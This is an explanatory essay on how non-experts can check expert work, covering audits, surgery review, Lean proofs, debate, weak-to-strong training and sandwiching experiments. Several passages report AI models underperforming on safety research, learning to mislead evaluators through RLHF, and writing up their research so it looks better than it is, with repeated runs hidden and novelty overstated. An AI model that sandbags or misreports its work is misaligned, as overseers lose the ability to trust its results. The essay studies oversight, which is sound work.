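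Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the factory, and repeat measurements gave them a reason to be careful. Copying only the cheapest part would be risky, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no one checking the work may stop visiting the factories.

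The repeat measurements are especially useful to an overseer without expertise, because an official who knows no chemistry can see that two readings of the same chimney disagree. Surgery is harder to measure, but a hospital can have two outside surgeons grade the same case without seeing each other's answers. The reviewers at Great Ormond Street took one case in five to a joint meeting to keep their grading consistent. Because they discussed these cases together, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate grades would be.

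Auditors in Gujarat could also take their own measurements, whereas those reviewing surgery mostly depend on the surgeon's notes. Jabbar's notes were sometimes incomplete or illegible, and poor records explain why the reviewers could reach no conclusion about 53 patients. If auditors treat missing records as harmless, they reward experts for keeping poor records. It is safer to count missing records as a failure in itself, and to have someone other than the expert collect the most important evidence, such as scans after an operation.

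### Giving an AI model the same job twice

AI developers can give the same model matched tasks and change only the stated purpose of the work, an audit that would be nearly impossible with a surgeon. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model works less hard on safety research than on other projects. The developer presents half of a set of matched coding tasks as safety research and the other half as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items when the work is described as safety research and 16% when it is described as capabilities research.

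The score of 10% is suspicious only because the same model scored 16% on matched work. Without that comparison, the low score could mean that the tasks were hard. As with seeded tests, a manager who can't read code can make the comparison if someone competent has prepared the tasks.

The comparison needs about 490 independent graded tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is feasible for an AI model, whereas Jabbar had only 333 surgical patients in five years.

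A matched comparison can reveal only the differences that somebody thinks to test. If a model did equally poor work under both descriptions, there would be no gap, and the tester would need another benchmark, such as an earlier model or a skilled person doing the same tasks. A gap also doesn't show whether the model is holding back, because the wording of the safety version may have made the tasks harder to understand.

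The comparison helps only if the developer acts on it, for example by training the model to refuse openly when it won't do a task properly. A lay principal can't tell deliberately poor research from an honest failure, but she can recognise an open refusal, ask for the reason and give the work to someone else.

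## Making expert work checkable by non-experts

A non-expert client needs an auditor only for work that she can't check herself, and sometimes she can ask for the work in a form that she can check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute with pen and paper. The easier the work is to check, the less it matters that the client couldn't have done it herself.

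### Buying a Moon landing without knowing rocketry

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people usually can't outsource work that requires expertise they lack. He is writing about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. According to *Training AI to do alignment research*, many AI companies plan to automate their safety research.

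Wentworth thinks a client who doesn't know the field may misunderstand what the expert says, and can't tell a real expert from someone who is confident but incompetent. Worse, she may never notice that the work has failed, and then she can't learn by trial and error.

Critics reply that people routinely delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because they can often tell whether it was done properly. President Kennedy could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the Moon and brought them home. He wouldn't have needed to understand rocketry to see whether one had succeeded.

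Judging experts by their results works when the client can describe success in advance, recognise it and afford the failed attempts. A shop owner who orders an app will notice if it is slow or crashes, but she may run out of money before she finds a competent developer. The result also has to show everything the client cares about, and the shop owner can't see whether the app stores her customers' passwords safely. Similarly, a Moon mission with a one-in-five chance of killing the crew would still bring them home four times in five, so Kennedy couldn't have judged from a safe return whether the builders had taken reasonable care.

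Wentworth is right about work that fails these conditions, and much alignment research probably fails them. A plan for controlling a very capable AI system may look sound until someone relies on it, and a serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

A review published with Wentworth's essay objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, someone who solved the alignment problem would fail to convince most of the people who matter. The objection seems right for readers with some training, and it fits Wentworth's advice that clients learn more about the field, since even partial knowledge helps. But judging an idea may be only slightly easier than inventing one. *Training AI to do alignment research* gives the example of a 2021 debate between two well-known researchers about how suddenly AI would advance. Both made reasonable points, and many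 people who followed the debate couldn't tell who was right.

### Asking for the evidence along with the answer

An overseer may be more skilled than a worker and still struggle to check the work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a worker who solves a Sudoku puzzle with many possible solutions but hands over only some of the squares. An overseer who is better at Sudoku would probably find a different solution, so she can't easily tell whether those squares belong to any valid one. If she asks for the finished grid, even a child can check it by looking at the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

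In Arbital's other example, which has no such remedy, the worker must supply pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. He could prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to read it, but he has no short way to prove that it doesn't. Likewise, a developer can show that a program prints invoices much more easily than he can show that it has no secret way in for thieves. Asking for evidence therefore helps clients most when a single demonstration would settle the question.

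### What a proof checker does

Mathematics offers the strongest example of checkable expert work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whether a famous mathematician, a student or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

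Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation will do. The conjecture concerns long lists of constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some lists nearly all the constraints can hold together, and in others almost none can. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of list apart is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

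Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean version, but that almost nobody had understood any of the release's proofs by the next day. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI and called its central construction bizarre. Mathematicians therefore had strong evidence that the conjecture was true before they knew why.

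Lean gives non-experts effective control over one kind of failure, because it rejects a proof with an invalid step, whoever wrote it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that authors have since retracted three of the release's 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version.

Running the check can require help. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the blog's author could check it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel has also had a bug, so passing the check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but not a guarantee.

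### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't tell whether the statement it has checked is the one the client had in mind. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers greater than zero. Here is a careless version:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0. An AI asked to settle the statement could return a correct one-line disproof that has no bearing on Fermat's theorem, which is about positive integers.

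The same thing can happen with ordinary software. Suppose a manager wants a program that sorts invoices by date, and a developer proves that its output is always in date order. A program that deletes every invoice also meets that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The manager should have also required the output to contain the same invoices as the input. She could have noticed this omission without reading any code if someone had explained the requirement to her in plain words.

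Statements in research mathematics are harder to check, because they may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One AI company recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

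Misstated problems may also be more common among an AI's successes than among its attempts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal conjectures are misstated, and an AI settles 60% of those, because the mistake makes them easy, but only 5% of the other 950. It would settle 30 misstated conjectures and about 48 correct ones, so nearly 40% of its successes would be worthless. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about number sequences, also says that misstated ones are probably easier to settle. But it mentions that reviewers examined all 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system had settled and found no misstatements.

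The best protection is to check that a statement is written correctly before anyone has a proof of it to defend. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which Google DeepMind researchers and outside contributors maintain. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition. Contributors also prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected, and AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When an AI system succeeds surprisingly easily, the statement has usually been written incorrectly. Contributors have fixed 291 such errors so far.

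When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, it used the statement already in this collection with only technical changes. OpenAI had therefore not written its own test. A layperson who can't check the mathematics can still ask who wrote the statement, whether they wrote it before the proof existed, and who has reviewed it since.

We can't yet rely on AI to do this review alone. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated part of the theory of machine learning into Lean. The AI missed three false statements in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples.

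### When the written argument differs from the checked one

A Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof of a true theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

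Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires a function to have four more derivatives than the result does, but the closest Lean version requires five more. They conclude that Lean hasn't checked the estimate as the paper states it, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

These differences may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an engineer who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results should use the version that Lean checked.

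### Debate before a weaker judge

Most expert work has no equivalent of Lean. Scalable oversight is research on how weaker judges can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and debate is one of its oldest proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set it out in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers to a question. They take turns making short arguments and attacking each other's, and a judge who couldn't have answered the question alone picks the winner. Developers can then train the models to win.

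Suppose a manager wants to know whether a 200-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One AI model answers yes and quotes clause 12. Another replies that clause 140 overrides clause 12 for existing customers. The manager now has to read only those two clauses. The method depends on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

In the 2018 paper, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit but could see only six pixels, which the debaters revealed one at a time. Two later experiments used long stories that only the debaters could read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated before human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models debated before both people and weaker models.

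| Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that sees six pixels (2018) | Six random pixels | 59% | 89% |
| People who can't read the story (Michael and colleagues) | One adviser, who may argue for the wrong answer | 74% | 84% |
| People who can't read the story (Khan and colleagues) | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models (Khan and colleagues) | No help | 48% | 76% |

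These gains are large, but in every row the judge mainly lacked information, which a debater could supply by revealing a pixel or quoting a sentence. A patient who read every page of her medical file would still not understand most of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested questions for which the judge could see everything the debaters could, including mathematics. On these, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered alone. An earlier study by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

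More recent results are mixed too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judging claims about Covid-19 were about 10 points more accurate after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how well weaker models would oversee stronger ones in four games. They assumed a gap in ability that, in chess, would make the stronger player about ten times as likely to win. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate overseers, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find malicious code hidden in a program.

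Long arguments are particularly dangerous because a single flawed step can be hard to find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake, and a judge who checks one step at random will find it sound 99% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that the opposing debater estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can win under certain assumptions, one of which is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. This is progress in theory, but a real argument may not meet the assumptions.

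Two debaters may also share a mistake, as similar models often do, and then neither will point it out.

### Training a strong model on a weak teacher's labels

Someone who can't judge every answer may still be able to train a better expert. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), researchers at OpenAI, studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on the correct answers. They measured success by

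share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot in earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, using a method that reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own full ability when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

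This result is encouraging, but a student can also learn its teacher's mistakes, especially if they follow a pattern. People who can't tell sound legal advice from advice that merely looks sound will label both as good, and a capable model may learn to produce whatever looks sound. Burns and colleagues also warn that their student's training data may have included examples of people doing similar tasks. Future models may have to do things no person has done.

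The method also gives the client no way to check a particular answer. The researchers needed the correct answers to know that the student had improved.

### Testing non-experts who have AI help

"Sandwiching" experiments measure whether non-experts can get reliable work from an AI that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed and named them in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts work with the model to get the best answer they can without consulting an expert. Experts then grade the result.

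Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using exam questions with known answers instead of live experts. People who could question an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people working without it. Even in an unfamiliar subject, a person can notice contradictions, ask for reasons and reject an answer that makes no sense.

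A model may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with a common method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. After this training, evaluators who had a few minutes for each answer found the models more convincing, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for reading questions and 18% for programming.

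Both sandwiching studies used models that developers have since replaced, but an organisation can repeat the experiment with its own staff and tools. It could have managers review 100 contracts with an AI's help, then pay lawyers to grade a sample. If the managers missed half the serious problems, it would know not to rely on that arrangement. Such experiments become harder to run as models overtake the experts, because nobody can then grade the results reliably.

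### AI research that looks better than it is

AI research seems easy to check because a new training method either raises a model's score or doesn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of two leading models on such work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on graphics chips to invent a training method. Epoch compared their results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

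On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that and for improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also described their methods as newer and more useful than they were. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate. They conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

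A useless method can look good if it is run many times and only the best score is reported. If its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the method's true average. A manager who knows nothing about machine learning can guard against this by asking for an automatic log of every run and for several new runs of the final version. As with the matched comparison of AI work under two descriptions, she only has to compare numbers, provided someone competent has set up the test.

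Other research doesn't produce a score. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI can more safely take over alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods than conceptual research, which is harder to judge. He hopes the first kind will then help with the second. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he adds that other fields face similar problems, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. But he warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

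### Results that come late or have nothing to compare with

Surgery is a credence good, a service whose quality buyers can't judge even after receiving it. This is true even when the result is visible, because a patient whose knee stops hurting in the year after her operation can't know how it would have felt that year without surgery.

Researchers can make that comparison across many patients. Moseley and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 180 people with knee arthritis to real keyhole surgery or to a sham operation in which surgeons only cut the skin. The patients who had real surgery did not report less pain or better function than the others at any point over the next two years. People can understand this result without knowing anything about knee surgery. But the trial could only show that the operation didn't help such patients on average, and many operations are too rare, urgent or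 varied for a similar trial.

Companies can sometimes make the comparison themselves. If a consultant or an AI model recommends a new pricing policy, the company can introduce it in 50 randomly chosen shops and compare their profits with those of 50 others. It can't test a merger with a competitor this way.

Delay causes a different problem. A hip implant that should last 20 years may show faults only after the surgeon has retired and the manufacturer has replaced the design. Early signs, such as movement of the implant visible on a scan after two years, can shorten the wait, but only if research has shown that they predict later failure. Experts who know they will be judged by an early sign may also learn to improve the sign without improving the result.

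Before an operation, a patient can ask her surgeon to write down what she should be able to do six weeks and a year afterward, and what would count as failure. This makes it harder for the surgeon to explain away a bad result. The written prediction doesn't protect her from an unnecessary operation, because a surgeon who operates on a healthy knee can safely predict that the knee will work well afterward.
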